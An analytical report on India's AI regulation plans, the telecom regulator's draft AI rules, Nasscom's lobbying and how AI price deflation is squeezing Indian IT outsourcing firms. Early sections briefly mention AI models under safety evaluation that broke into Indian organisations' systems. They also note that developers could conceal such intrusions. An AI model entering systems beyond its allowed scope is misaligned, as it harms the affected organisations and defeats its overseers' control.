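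All these measures help Indian organisations defend themselves, and the regulators took them under existing powers. They probably help more in the short run than an AI law would. CERT-In found that the weaknesses behind the AI-driven incidents were conventional, such as exposed passwords, which a company can fix regardless of who or what is attacking. A law on frontier developers would also do little about criminals using open-source tools.

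Existing powers look much less adequate for the models that got outside their developers' tests. CERT-In learned about those intrusions because the companies chose to report them. India's six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents is of little use when the victim does not know about the incident, and a developer that wanted to hide an intrusion could have decided not to report it.

### What the law is expected to cover

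Vaishnaw has said in broad terms that the consultation paper will cover safety and security in the use of AI, deepfakes, harm to users, skilling and reskilling, and the inclusion of people the technology might leave behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) also lists psychological risks. The planned approach is "techno-legal", the government's term for enforcing policy through both law and technical tools, such as labels on AI-generated content.

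This approach suits deepfakes fairly well, because a label or hidden marker can stay attached to a video and a platform can check for it automatically. It is less clear how it would work for dangerous capabilities. A label on a model's output doesn't show whether the model could break into a power company's network. Someone has to test the model, and the law would have to specify who does so, when, and what happens if the model fails.

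Vaishnaw has also said that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). This could mean either that companies will carry most of the legal duties or that they will largely regulate themselves, which is close to what the 2025 guidelines already ask for. The law would be much weaker in the second case.

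His most definite announcement that day concerned government purchasing. Officials will draw up a list of approved companies and start-ups, and only those on it may bid for AI projects from central and state government departments. The list is meant to ensure that departments use AI safely. It gives the government leverage over its suppliers, but would not affect a developer in California that sells nothing to Indian departments.

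As of early December 2026, neither Krishnan nor Vaishnaw had publicly proposed a specific duty on frontier developers, such as testing models before release or reporting serious incidents to Indian officials. Their public remarks were more general. Krishnan spoke in July of "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", without listing any. The news agency IANS reported at the same time that policymakers were working on a framework to address the risks of frontier models while leaving flexibility for start-ups and researchers. On 23 October Vaishnaw called for human oversight of AI systems and urged the countries with the most advanced AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. CERT-In's June guidelines do impose duties on technology suppliers, but these concern protecting products from AI-driven attacks, and the measures that Prasada listed did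 not include testing frontier models for the dangers they pose.

The plans are therefore poorly matched to what probably prompted them. The government seems to have decided it needed a law because AI models can attack software, yet the contents it has announced would mostly have made sense in 2024. The delay leaves time, and the consultation paper could still correct this. Given the October incidents, an obvious first step would be to require developers to tell CERT-In promptly when one of their models has entered an Indian system. This would add little work for developers, and some already do it voluntarily.

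Enforcement would be harder. At the same July event, Krishnan complained that many providers of VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, ignore India's registration system and operate from abroad. Foreign AI developers could try the same, but the large ones have paying customers in India and would have more to lose.

### The telecom regulator's draft

While MeitY worked on its paper, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) drafted detailed rules for its own sector. It issued the draft on 30 October. The rules cover licensed telecom companies and firms authorised to build or run networks, if they use AI or plan to. EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) sets out the main duties.

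Each company would need an AI policy approved by its board and reviewed at least once a year. It would sort its AI systems into high, medium and low risk by their importance to the network and their possible effects on finances, operations and consumers. Before any system went into use, the company would have to assess its impact and check that it worked as intended, and a designated officer would have to approve it. If an operator used an AI agent to reroute calls when a mast fails, for example, people would supervise the agent. If it cut off a district's phones, the company would have to record and investigate the failure, and report it to TRAI if it was serious enough. TRAI also wants a central database of AI incidents and another of harm to telecom users.

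This prior approval is very different from the permission rule that MeitY issued and withdrew in March 2024, because the company's own officer gives it and no government official can hold up a product. However, the officer works for the business that wants to launch the product, a conflict of interest that the reporting duty partly checks. Parts of the scheme have a precedent in finance, where the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) included an outline for a board policy on AI and a sample form for reporting incidents.

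MeitY welcomed the draft. Ministry sources told the news agency PTI that sectoral regulators should go ahead, because critical infrastructure faces larger risks and can bear tighter rules, whereas "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". This is a good argument against making a small firm with a customer-service chatbot follow the same procedures as a phone network, but a poor one against duties on frontier developers, since only a handful of companies would have to comply. If the ministry applies it to both, the general law will probably be light and leave the substantive obligations to regulators such as TRAI.

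Those regulators can reach a frontier developer only indirectly. Under the draft, a telecom company would be responsible for an AI system's results even if it bought the system, so it might insist that the supplier share test results or accept liability. A large operator might get such terms more easily from a small Indian vendor than from one of the few companies that build frontier models. The draft concerns AI that telecom companies themselves use. It is unclear whether TRAI's reporting rules would apply if another company's model broke into a network during a safety test, as happened to the organisations in CERT-In's October advisory. TRAI took comments until 27 November and set no date for a final decision.

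## How does AI threaten the outsourcing model, and how much damage has it done?

AI has forced India's large outsourcing companies to lower their prices. Most of them were growing by less than 3% a year in late 2026, but their profit margins have held up. The losses so far have mainly hurt shareholders and graduates looking for a first job, and were partly caused by weak demand from clients.

### How an outsourcing company makes money

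Outsourcing profits start with a difference in wages. A bank in New York pays an Indian company less for a programmer in Bengaluru than it would pay a local employee, and the Indian company still charges the bank much more than the programmer costs. The industry calls this labour arbitrage.

Outsourcing companies sell this work in two main ways. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for each hour worked. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum for a project or a service, such as running its servers, and the company keeps the savings if the work takes fewer hours than planned.

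The staff form a pyramid, with many junior engineers at the bottom and a few managers at the top. Juniors are cheap, and clients often pay for the team as a whole, so the juniors earn the company a large part of its margin. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has six juniors who cost $10 an hour each, three mid-level engineers who cost $20 and a manager who costs $40. The team costs $160 an hour. If the client pays an average of $30 an hour per person, the company takes in $300 and keeps $140, or 47%, before paying for offices, sales and idle staff.

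Now suppose AI tools let the team do the same work with three fewer juniors, cutting its cost to $130. On an hourly contract at the same average rate, the bill falls to $210 and the company keeps $80, or 38%. Its revenue falls, and so does its margin, because the juniors were the most profitable people on the team. On a fixed-price contract, the client still pays $300, so the company keeps $170, more than before.

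That gain lasts until the contract comes up for renewal and the client asks for a share. Dev Chandrasekhar, a partner at the advisory firm Transcendum, told The Week in July 2026 that the pressure was on revenue and not yet on margins, because outsourcing companies were "capturing the productivity before passing it on". He expected that to change as contracts were renewed.

### Where AI cuts in

Clients asked for discounts at renewal long before AI, since a supplier usually gets more efficient at a job over time. According to the broker Nomura, these discounts were typically 15–25%, and AI has raised clients' savings to 25–40%. Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), which summarises Nomura's report, adds that the cuts are deepest in the classic outsourcing jobs of building applications, maintaining them and running infrastructure. Sandeep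 Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized company Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25–30% less.

Competition makes the discounts larger. In July, Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, said some rivals were guaranteeing prices on the assumption that productivity would rise by 70–80% over five to seven years, according to the August 2026 Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. He called some of their behaviour "irrational" and said his company had declined to take such risks. Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense. A company that has guaranteed such a price will probably lose money unless AI tools keep getting better.

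Executives told Reuters that clients were using AI to do tasks themselves, which removes some work from the outsourcing market. For example, an insurer that once hired twenty outside engineers to maintain its claims software might now manage with a few of its own employees and an AI coding agent. This is worse for the outsourcing company than a discount, because it loses the whole contract. The loss is also harder to measure, since unsigned contracts do not appear in company accounts and the executives gave no figures.

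Contracts are also shifting from paying for hours worked to paying for outcomes, such as invoices processed correctly. K Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, told Reuters that about 80% of the company's contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now depended on such measures. An unnamed person with knowledge of the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023. The 80% figure covers only business services, which are probably the easiest place to start because counting invoices is simpler than agreeing on what makes software good.

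Two other deals give a better idea of what clients can now demand. In February 2026 Cognizant, an American company with most of its staff in India, agreed to split the savings from AI with the German manufacturer Daimler Truck. HCLTech accepted tougher terms in June 2025 in a multiyear contract to manage cloud systems for E.ON, a German utility. It gets nothing for the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and specific business results. People familiar with the contracts described these terms to Reuters, and none of the four companies confirmed them.

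Outcome-based contracts can benefit outsourcing companies. If HCLTech automates the work faster than it promised, it can profit without billing another hour. But the contract moves risk from E.ON to HCLTech, which has to pay its engineers for a year before it earns anything and then depends on results that E.ON partly controls. A large company can afford a few contracts like this. The danger would be much greater if a company signed most of its business on these terms and the AI tools then saved less than it expected.

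The last change is in the staff pyramid. V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, told Reuters that the "pyramid model is gone" because coding agents can now do the basic coding that entry-level engineers used to do. Ashutosh Sharma of the research firm Forrester told The Week that demand was moving towards mid-level specialists, but large engineering teams still valued juniors, so the workforce would look like "a standing pentagon". Chandrasekhar expects a smaller bottom layer of people who check AI-written code.

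A smaller bottom layer removes the big companies' most profitable hours, as in the illustration above, and makes their size less useful. Large companies used to win contracts partly because they could put thousands of engineers on a job. If fifty people with AI tools can do the same work, a mid-sized rival can compete. Experts also told Singapore's CNA, in *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026), that hiring fewer graduates could leave India short of experienced workers later, unless companies and universities do more to train young people.

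### What a bigger discount costs

A hypothetical example shows how much AI deflation might reduce revenue from the same work. Suppose a fifth of a company's revenue comes up for renewal each year, and AI raises the usual discount from 20% to 32.5%, the midpoints of Nomura's two ranges.

Before AI, renewals cost the company 20% of a fifth of its revenue, or 4% a year, which it had to replace with new work just to stand still. With the larger discount they cost 6.5%. The extra loss from AI is therefore:

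0.20 × (0.325 − 0.20) = 0.025, or 2.5% of revenue a year.

Nomura estimated in December 2026 that AI deflation would reduce the revenue of Indian IT companies by 3–4% in FY27. The example falls short of that, but small changes to its assumptions close the gap:

| Revenue up for renewal each year | Old discount | New discount | Extra loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32.5% | 2.5% |
| 25%, both before and after AI | 20% | 32.5% | 3.1% |
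| 20% | 20% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 20% before AI, 25% after | 20% | 32.5% | 4.1% |

The figure that most plausibly needs correction is the share of contracts that clients reopen. In September 2025 Jatin Dalal, Cognizant's chief financial officer, told Nomura's analysts that clients had historically renegotiated 15–20% of contracts each year, and that he expected this to rise towards 25% as they saw what AI could save (Bardia 2025, *Clients nudge IT firms to redo contracts as AI spells savings*). Contracts have also become shorter, so they come up for renewal sooner. Dalal expected savings of 20–25%, below the 25–40% that Nomura reported fourteen months later.

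The example also leaves out losses that do not involve a renewal. On a time-and-materials contract, the bill shrinks as soon as AI reduces the hours, even if the hourly rate stays the same. The broker Kotak saw this by August, with lower spending and volumes in software development, according to ANI's *AI Deflation, Weak Demand to Keep IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). The example exaggerates the loss in one way, because it applies each new price to a full year. A contract that renews in January reduces FY27 revenue for only three months.

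All this suggests that Nomura's estimate is reasonable but imprecise. If it held for TCS, which has annual revenue of about $30 billion, the company would need roughly $0.9–1.2 billion of new business a year just to offset AI deflation.

### Growth and profits

The results for July to September 2026 show slow growth at most of the large companies and solid margins at all of them. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, collected the figures. The growth rates compare the quarter with the same one a year earlier and exclude changes in exchange rates:

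| Company | Revenue growth | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24% |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21% |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| Wipro (IT services revenue) | 0.6% | 16.5% |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Reuters' *India's Infosys lowers annual revenue growth forecast* (2026) reported that Infosys's revenue rose 10.7% in rupees, but the weaker rupee inflated that figure. A falling rupee also supports margins, because the companies earn mostly in foreign currency and pay most of their staff in rupees. Kotak listed it among the reasons profits had held up, along with layoffs, late or smaller pay rises and lower bonuses. These protect margins for a while, but companies can't keep cutting bonuses indefinitely, and they don't control the exchange rate.

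AI has also helped margins. HCLTech's margin rose by 1.3 percentage points in a quarter, which the company attributed partly to its internal use of AI. This fits Chandrasekhar's account, in which companies save on labour first and pass on the savings later, so stable margins are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

Some mid-sized companies have grown much faster. In April to June 2026, revenue in dollars rose 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, but only 1–3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Kotak found that the large companies bore most of the pressure from AI because they had the most existing work to lose. A smaller company can offer steep savings on a contract that a rival holds without reducing its own revenue.

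New orders look stronger than revenue. Infosys reported large deals worth $5.2 billion for July to September, up from $3.1 billion a year earlier, and on the same day lowered its FY27 growth forecast from 1.5–3% to 1–2%. One reason is that many large deals are meant to cut the client's costs. A client might replace five suppliers with one and demand a lower total price, so the winner reports a big contract while the industry's revenue shrinks. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) found that smaller projects, which used to drive growth, had become harder to win.

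The companies point to their AI revenue as a sign of recovery. TCS reported AI revenue at an annual rate of $3.1 billion, just over 10% of its total, and Infosys put its share at 10.5%. HCLTech earned $219 million in the quarter from what it calls advanced AI, up 78% in a year. EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as 'Anti-AI' Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026) pointed out that these numbers are not directly comparable, since the companies measure AI revenue differently. It is also unclear how much of the revenue is additional. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) raised the possibility that AI work was replacing traditional services.

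Infosys's figures suggest that a good deal of it is. EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $5.145 billion, so AI brought in about $540 million. AI revenue had grown 29%, or about $120 million, since the previous quarter, but total revenue had grown only 1.2%, or about $60 million. The rest of the business must therefore have shrunk by about $60 million, or 1.3%.

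Part of that decline may be due to reclassification. If a team that maintains a client's software starts using AI agents, Infosys might move the contract from the traditional category to the AI category, even if neither side's spending changes. In that case the traditional business is shrinking less than it seems and the AI business is growing less, so the total across both is the safest measure.

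### Jobs and graduate hiring

TCS carried out the industry's largest layoffs of the AI era in 2025. Reuters put the number at more than 12,000, while *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) put it at nearly 20,000. The larger figure may include people who resigned during the same period and were not replaced. As of August 2026, no other Indian IT company had announced mass layoffs.

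Employment at the biggest companies then recovered slightly. The top five added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, when the TCS layoffs held the total down. TCS accounted for 13,537 of the 2026 additions (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*), so the other four together added only about 2,500. Wipro's workforce shrank considerably between July and September.

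The increase is a poor measure of demand, because many graduates start work in the second half of the calendar year. In Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), Ramkumar Ramamoorthy, a partner at the advisory firm Catalincs, warned against treating it as an early sign of recovery. The five companies have more than a million employees between them, and Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, expected them to add fewer than 30,000–40,000 people over the full year, the lowest number in a decade.

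TCS is still hiring juniors. It offered jobs to 25,000 graduates for FY27, and about 24,000 had joined by the end of September. Since its total workforce grew by 13,537, departures must have exceeded all its other hiring by more than 10,000. This is normal turnover in a staff pyramid, where experienced people leave and graduates join at the bottom. Infosys was aiming for 20,000 graduates. The pyramid was still operating at both companies in 2026, although Balakrishnan may turn out to be right about it.

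Graduates' prospects have clearly worsened across the wider market. The job site foundit reported in August that one in four entry-level IT jobs had disappeared within a year, according to IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026). The estimate seems to be based on the IT industry's share of graduate hiring, which fell from 32% to 24%. If so, the number of jobs fell by closer to a third, because graduate hiring across the economy also fell by 10%.

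But foundit also reported that demand for people in IT occupations rose by 10%, while hiring by the IT industry fell by 6%. Banks, manufacturers, healthcare companies and global capability centres were creating technology jobs that outsourcing companies would once have created. Experienced engineers can often move to these employers, but this is harder for graduates with no work experience. Hiring grew only for people with seven to ten years of experience.

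Even graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering colleges, have noticed the change. Companies offered them fewer conventional software jobs and more specialised ones in the recruitment season that began in December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements* (2026). Six months earlier, Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) had reported that technology vacancies had fallen overall, but demand for skills in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity was steady.

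Aditya Jhaver, a director at the rating agency Crisil, doubts that mass recruitment will return even if revenue growth recovers to double digits. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha, 2026) quoted him as saying that clients wanted "the same outcomes with fewer people". If he is right, India could have a healthy outsourcing industry that no longer gives large numbers of graduates their first job, which would be a bigger problem for the government than for the companies.

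### Share prices

Investors reacted much more strongly than clients did. In early 2026 the Nifty IT index fell more than 20% from its recent high, and the major Indian IT companies lost nearly 6 trillion rupees (roughly $65 billion) in market value. Outlook Business' *From Wall Street to Dalal Street, the Billable-Hour Era Is Being Questioned* attributed the sell-off to investors, who had begun to doubt that revenue could keep growing at the same pace if AI reduced the hours in each contract. Most companies still reported steady orders.

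The index had not recovered by August, and its ten companies had lost a combined $73 billion since the start of the year. On 8 October TCS shares closed at 2,075 rupees, down 35.7% for the year, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). TCS and HCLTech shares then rose sharply after the companies reported growth in AI revenue. Infosys shares fell as much as 4% on the first trading day after the company lowered its forecast, according to Free Press Journal's *Infosys Shares Fall 4% After Q2 Results*.

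These losses hurt shareholders, but they don't measure the damage AI has already done. TCS lost more than a third of its market value in a year when its revenue was growing again and its operating margin was 24%. The lower price makes sense only if investors, rightly or wrongly, expect much lower profits in later years or have become so unsure of the future that they will pay much less for the same expected profit.

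### How much of the damage is due to AI?

The industry would have had a difficult few years even without AI. Its revenue has grown at low single-digit rates since FY24, which Crisil blames on both weak global demand and AI. Clients have put off optional projects because of wars and economic uncertainty. In September 2025 Nomura's analysts named tariff uncertainty and AI deflation as causes of low spending. A year later Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, said his large clients faced problems including wars, interest rates and tariffs, and that AI was both creating growth and pushing down prices.

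Adding Nomura's estimate of 3–4% back to the growth of TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro gives rates of roughly 4% to 7%. That is still below the double-digit growth the industry was used to, so AI price cuts cannot be the whole explanation for the slowdown. The calculation also overstates what growth would have been without AI, because it adds back the revenue lost to AI without subtracting the revenue from new AI work. AI's net effect on revenue is therefore smaller than 3–4%.

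The differences between industries also point to causes other than AI. Infosys's revenue from life sciences rose by 32.5% in the year to September, while its revenue from retail fell by 7.7% and from technology companies by 17.3%. If cheaper coding were the main cause, revenue from all these clients should have moved more similarly. Technology companies are a possible exception, because they are probably the clients best able to bring work in-house and do it with AI.

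Weak demand doesn't explain everything either. Persistent and Coforge faced the same wars and tariffs as TCS and grew many times faster. Large companies have always found it harder to grow quickly, and acquisitions can add to a smaller company's growth, but both mid-sized companies had grown by double digits for at least eight quarters. Clients were evidently still willing to pay for outside engineers, but they were giving less of that money to the companies with the largest workforces.

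Visa costs have probably had only a small effect on revenue, since they mainly raise the cost of sending Indian staff abroad. TCS used more subcontractors in July to September, and its chief financial officer said the increase was "not entirely" linked to higher visa costs. He said subcontracting had risen both overseas and in India, where visa costs don't apply.

Global capability centres are the hardest factor to separate from AI. When an American bank moves work from Infosys to its own office in Hyderabad, Infosys loses the contract but India keeps most of the jobs. The bank may have wanted more control, or AI may have made a small in-house team sufficient, and often both reasons apply. The centres also bring the outsourcing companies some business. Kotak found that foreign companies were hiring them to set up new centres, and Nomura expects some owners to sell existing centres to IT companies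 over the next one to two years.

### Will it get worse?

The brokers mostly agree that AI will eventually help the industry, but they disagree about how much harm it will do first. Nomura is the most optimistic about timing. It expects the drag from AI deflation to start easing within two or three quarters, growth to improve in FY28 and AI's contribution to become more visible in FY29. It argues that a large part of the industry's business has already gone through one round of price cuts, and that comments from TCS, Infosys and Cognizant suggest deflation has stopped accelerating.

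That argument depends on the second round of cuts being smaller than the first. It should be smaller if AI improves only slowly from here, because a client who has already received the savings from AI-assisted coding has little more to ask for. But if models improve as much before the next renewal as they did before the last one, the client can demand another large discount. The first round is also unfinished. A fifth to a quarter of contracts come up for renewal each year, so two years of renewals would cover only 40–50% of them.

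CLSA, another broker, expects a longer wait. It thinks new AI work could outweigh revenue deflation by FY30, with growth reaching mid to high single digits by FY31, according to Webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). In August it saw no evidence that large companies were making major cuts to their outsourcing budgets because of AI. Its forecast assumes that cheaper AI will lead clients to start many more projects and that they will still need outside engineers for them. It acknowledged that software and hardware companies might take a larger share of the money.

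Systematix, an Indian broker, takes continued progress in AI more seriously. It found that price pressure was stable in July to September but could intensify as models become more efficient. It expects new demand to outweigh this pressure only in the long term, as the falling cost of using models makes more projects worthwhile. Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026) describes one such project, in which Cognizant used AI to rebuild a logistics company's transport software for 37% less than the conventional cost. If every project became that much cheaper, clients would have to buy 59% more projects for the industry's revenue to stay the same.

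Such an increase is possible because most large companies have old software that they want to replace but have never been able to afford to. Ashok Soota, chairman of the IT company Happiest Minds, told The Week that his company had felt no price pressure and that passing on savings had led clients to order more. But Happiest Minds is much smaller than TCS or Infosys, and Kotak expects deflation to outweigh new AI work in the near to medium term. Krithivasan has said that TCS has so far replaced the revenue it lost to AI, and that its growth will depend on how far it can stay ahead of those losses.

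Balakrishnan's prediction about the pyramid depends least on further progress in AI, because it concerns basic coding, which he says coding agents can already do. It is also compatible with the brokers' forecasts, because revenue could recover while the companies hire few juniors.

All these forecasters have commercial interests. Nomura, CLSA, Systematix and Kotak serve investors who trade IT shares, and their analysts need access to the companies they write about. Their forecasts still have some value, and Kotak's and Systematix's near-term views are unflattering to the industry. But there is reason for caution about Nomura's evidence that deflation has stopped accelerating, because part of it comes from three companies that want investors to believe this. CLSA said that it "prefers to believe" in strong long-term growth, which suggests that its forecast for FY31 is partly a matter of preference.

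The recovery forecasts also all assume limits on what AI can do. Nomura considers the threat of obsolescence overstated because businesses will still need outside companies to connect AI tools to their systems and manage their requirements. This is true of the tools clients use now, but it would stop being true if AI agents could learn how a bank's old systems work, agree on the requirements with its managers and carry out the integration themselves. Outsourcing companies would then get little work from new demand for AI, however fast it grew.

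## What do the IT companies want from AI policy?

India's IT companies, speaking mainly through Nasscom, want light AI regulation and public money to help them move into AI services. They got most of the rules they wanted in the 2025 guidelines but lost a dispute over copyright a month later. They asked for the public money in November 2026.

### Rules for harms that have already happened

Nasscom was commenting on AI policy before ChatGPT existed. Its *Feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) Consultation Paper* (2022) dealt with AI in telecoms. Nasscom wrote it with the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry association for privacy and cybersecurity.

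Nasscom's comments on the draft AI guidelines in early 2025 mattered more. According to the summary in its March policy newsletter (Nasscom 2025), it wanted the government to support innovation and deal with "real and observable harms" without prescriptive rules. It also complained that the draft was out of date, because the subcommittee that drafted it had apparently finished in early 2024.

The final guidelines pleased Nasscom. It called the committee's statement that India did not need a separate AI law "a near-verbatim reflection of our position", according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025). The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025) quoted Nasscom as saying the guidelines put into practice a model that the industry, "led by Nasscom, has consistently proposed".

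The text supports much of this claim, though a trade association has reason to exaggerate its success to its members. The committee advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals and licences, unless they were necessary. That advice would normally rule out anything like the March 2024 permission rule.

Nasscom went further than the committee by praising the guidelines for not regulating "hypothetical harms". The committee had recommended human oversight in critical sectors without waiting for an accident. Applied strictly, Nasscom's principle would rule out any duty to prevent loss of control until an AI system had escaped control and hurt someone.

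The principle became a weaker argument against frontier rules in October 2026, when CERT-In disclosed the intrusions by models under evaluation, because these were real incidents that investigators could observe. Nasscom could now support requiring developers to report such incidents without contradicting anything it said in 2025.

Nasscom wanted the government to rely on existing laws, find real gaps and make targeted amendments before considering a new AI law covering every sector. Krishnan's reasoning in July 2026 roughly followed this order. He said existing laws had been enough to deal with deepfakes but might not be enough for newer problems. Nasscom could still object that the government had skipped the amendments.

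### Liability and foreign rules

Nasscom also welcomed graded liability, the guidelines' principle that a company's responsibility should depend on its role and conduct. This matters to companies that install other companies' models. Suppose TCS builds an American model into an insurer's claims system, and the system wrongly rejects thousands of claims. The insurer will probably blame TCS first. Under graded liability, TCS should be responsible for careless installation or testing, and the developer for faults in the model that TCS could not have found.

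An outsourcing company could therefore benefit from binding duties on frontier developers. If developers had to test their models and share the results, TCS would know more about what it was installing and could more easily show who was at fault. But Nasscom is poorly placed to ask for such duties, because it also represents large American technology companies. Google and Amazon Web Services attended the first meeting of its data-centre group, according to its May newsletter (Nasscom, 2025).

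Nasscom's members disagree about more than liability. In the March newsletter, Nasscom also reported asking MeitY for incentives and infrastructure for global capability centres, some of which take work away from the outsourcing companies. Nasscom's requests are a compromise among its members, and TCS or Infosys might ask for something different if they lobbied alone.

Nasscom asked the government to build the capacity to deal with developments in AI rules in key overseas markets. Light regulation in India gives the industry only limited help because 78% of its revenue comes from exports. If Wipro builds a recruitment tool for a German manufacturer, the tool has to meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI, whatever MeitY decides.

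The large exporters probably have less reason than Indian start-ups to fight a domestic law. A company that already keeps test records for European clients could reuse them in India at little extra cost, while a start-up that sells only in India would have to create them from scratch. Foreign rules also create work that outsourcing companies can sell, such as documenting and auditing a client's AI systems.

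### The copyright dispute

Developers train AI models on books, articles, songs and pictures, many of them under copyright. In 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up a committee to decide how Indian law should treat this use. Its members came from the department, MeitY, Nasscom, the legal profession and universities, according to Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's working paper on generative AI and copyright*.

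Nasscom wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers copy works for training without permission or payment. It would have covered commercial training as long as the developer had lawful access to the material. Owners of freely accessible web pages could have opted out by adding a machine-readable notice. Nasscom argued that training was "incidental, non-expressive and computational", and therefore did not amount to the unfair copying that copyright law exists to prevent.

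The committee's working paper, *One nation one license one payment*, released on 8 December 2025, proposed a compulsory licence instead. Developers could train on anything they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their global revenue once they commercialised their models. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a single body would collect the money for creators.

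The rate would fall in proportion to the share of its training data that the developer owned. At a standard rate of 1%, a developer that owned half of its training data would pay 0.5% of its revenue.

Nasscom formally dissented, calling the royalties a "tax on innovation" and saying that owners should be able to reserve their work from mining, according to *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). Sharma (2025), in *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan*, reported that Nasscom also objected on technical and enforcement grounds. The rest of the committee replied that small creators might lack the means to enforce an opt-out. This is reasonable, because a poet can post a notice on a personal website but has no practical way to check whether developers obey it.

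MeitY supported the compulsory licence, and asked for a revenue threshold below which developers would pay nothing and a robust system for distributing the money. Its support for Nasscom had limits, even though a month earlier it had published guidelines that Nasscom considered almost its own. Copyright owners did not get everything they wanted either, since Indian broadcasters had asked for a system in which developers would need their explicit consent.

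The defeat probably hurt the outsourcing companies less than the developers, who would pay most of the royalties. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had asked for a similar exception, and the American trade association CCIA (2026) asked for one too.

The outsourcing companies still had an interest in the result. The working paper names TCS and Infosys among the companies that took part or sent in their views. They often fine-tune existing models for clients. The committee proposed that a developer accused of using someone else's material for fine-tuning would have to prove that it had used only its own. If the final law treats an outsourcing company as a developer, Infosys might need detailed records of every document it used to adapt a bank's chatbot.

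### Money to adapt

Nasscom responded most directly to AI deflation in its recommendations for the 2027–28 national budget. It asked for an "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme" to run for an initial three years, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). It argued that AI is changing what clients want, how companies do the work and how they charge for it.

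Nasscom proposed a three-year scheme in which the government would help IT companies develop AI products and services, retrain employees and create jobs. It also wanted cybersecurity support for small businesses and changes to the tax on employee stock options, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*.

There is a fair economic case for subsidising retraining. If Wipro spends six months teaching an engineer to supervise AI agents, a rival or a global capability centre can hire that engineer the following month. Companies therefore tend to train fewer people than would be good for the country.

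The case for subsidising new products is weaker, at least for the largest companies. TCS had an operating margin of 24% in late 2026 and strong reasons to develop AI services with its own money, so a subsidy might pay it for work it would have done anyway. Smaller companies and people who have already lost their jobs have a better claim to support, because they have less money to spend on adapting.

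### How the industry reaches officials

Much of Nasscom's lobbying is routine. Its March 2025 newsletter describes a meeting with the head of the national board for indirect taxes, another with the state tax commissioner in Karnataka, and a request to the securities regulator for at least six more months to comply with a proposed rule. The telecom regulator accepted Nasscom's advice not to license content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to users. The regulator set aside another request as outside the scope of its consultation.

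Nasscom also helps write the voluntary standards that the government prefers to binding ones. The government told the upper house in December 2024 that Nasscom and companies were working on voluntary guidelines for safe AI (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The following year, the drafting committee cited Nasscom's *Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* as an example of a voluntary measure. This gives companies more influence than commenting on an official's draft would, because they decide what the first draft contains.

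Personal connections matter too. Debjani Ghosh was president of Nasscom in 2023, when she joined the subcommittee that wrote the draft AI guidelines. She left Nasscom in late 2024 and became a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog. She then served on the committee that wrote the final guidelines and later wrote a foreword to NITI Aayog's roadmap for the IT services industry.

The guidelines, in the text issued by the Press Information Bureau, list eleven people on the drafting committee:

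| Person | Affiliation in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Balaraman Ravindran (chairman) | IIT Madras |
| Abhishek Singh | MeitY |
| Debjani Ghosh | NITI Aayog; president of Nasscom until 2024 |
| Kalika Bali | IndiaAI Mission, adviser on safe and trusted AI |
| Rahul Matthan | Trilegal, a law firm |
| Amlan Mohanty | NITI Aayog, non-resident fellow |
| Sharad Sharma | iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software product industry |
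| Kavita Bhatia | MeitY and IndiaAI Mission |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | MeitY |
| Avinash Agarwal | Department of Telecommunications |
| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan | IndiaAI Mission |

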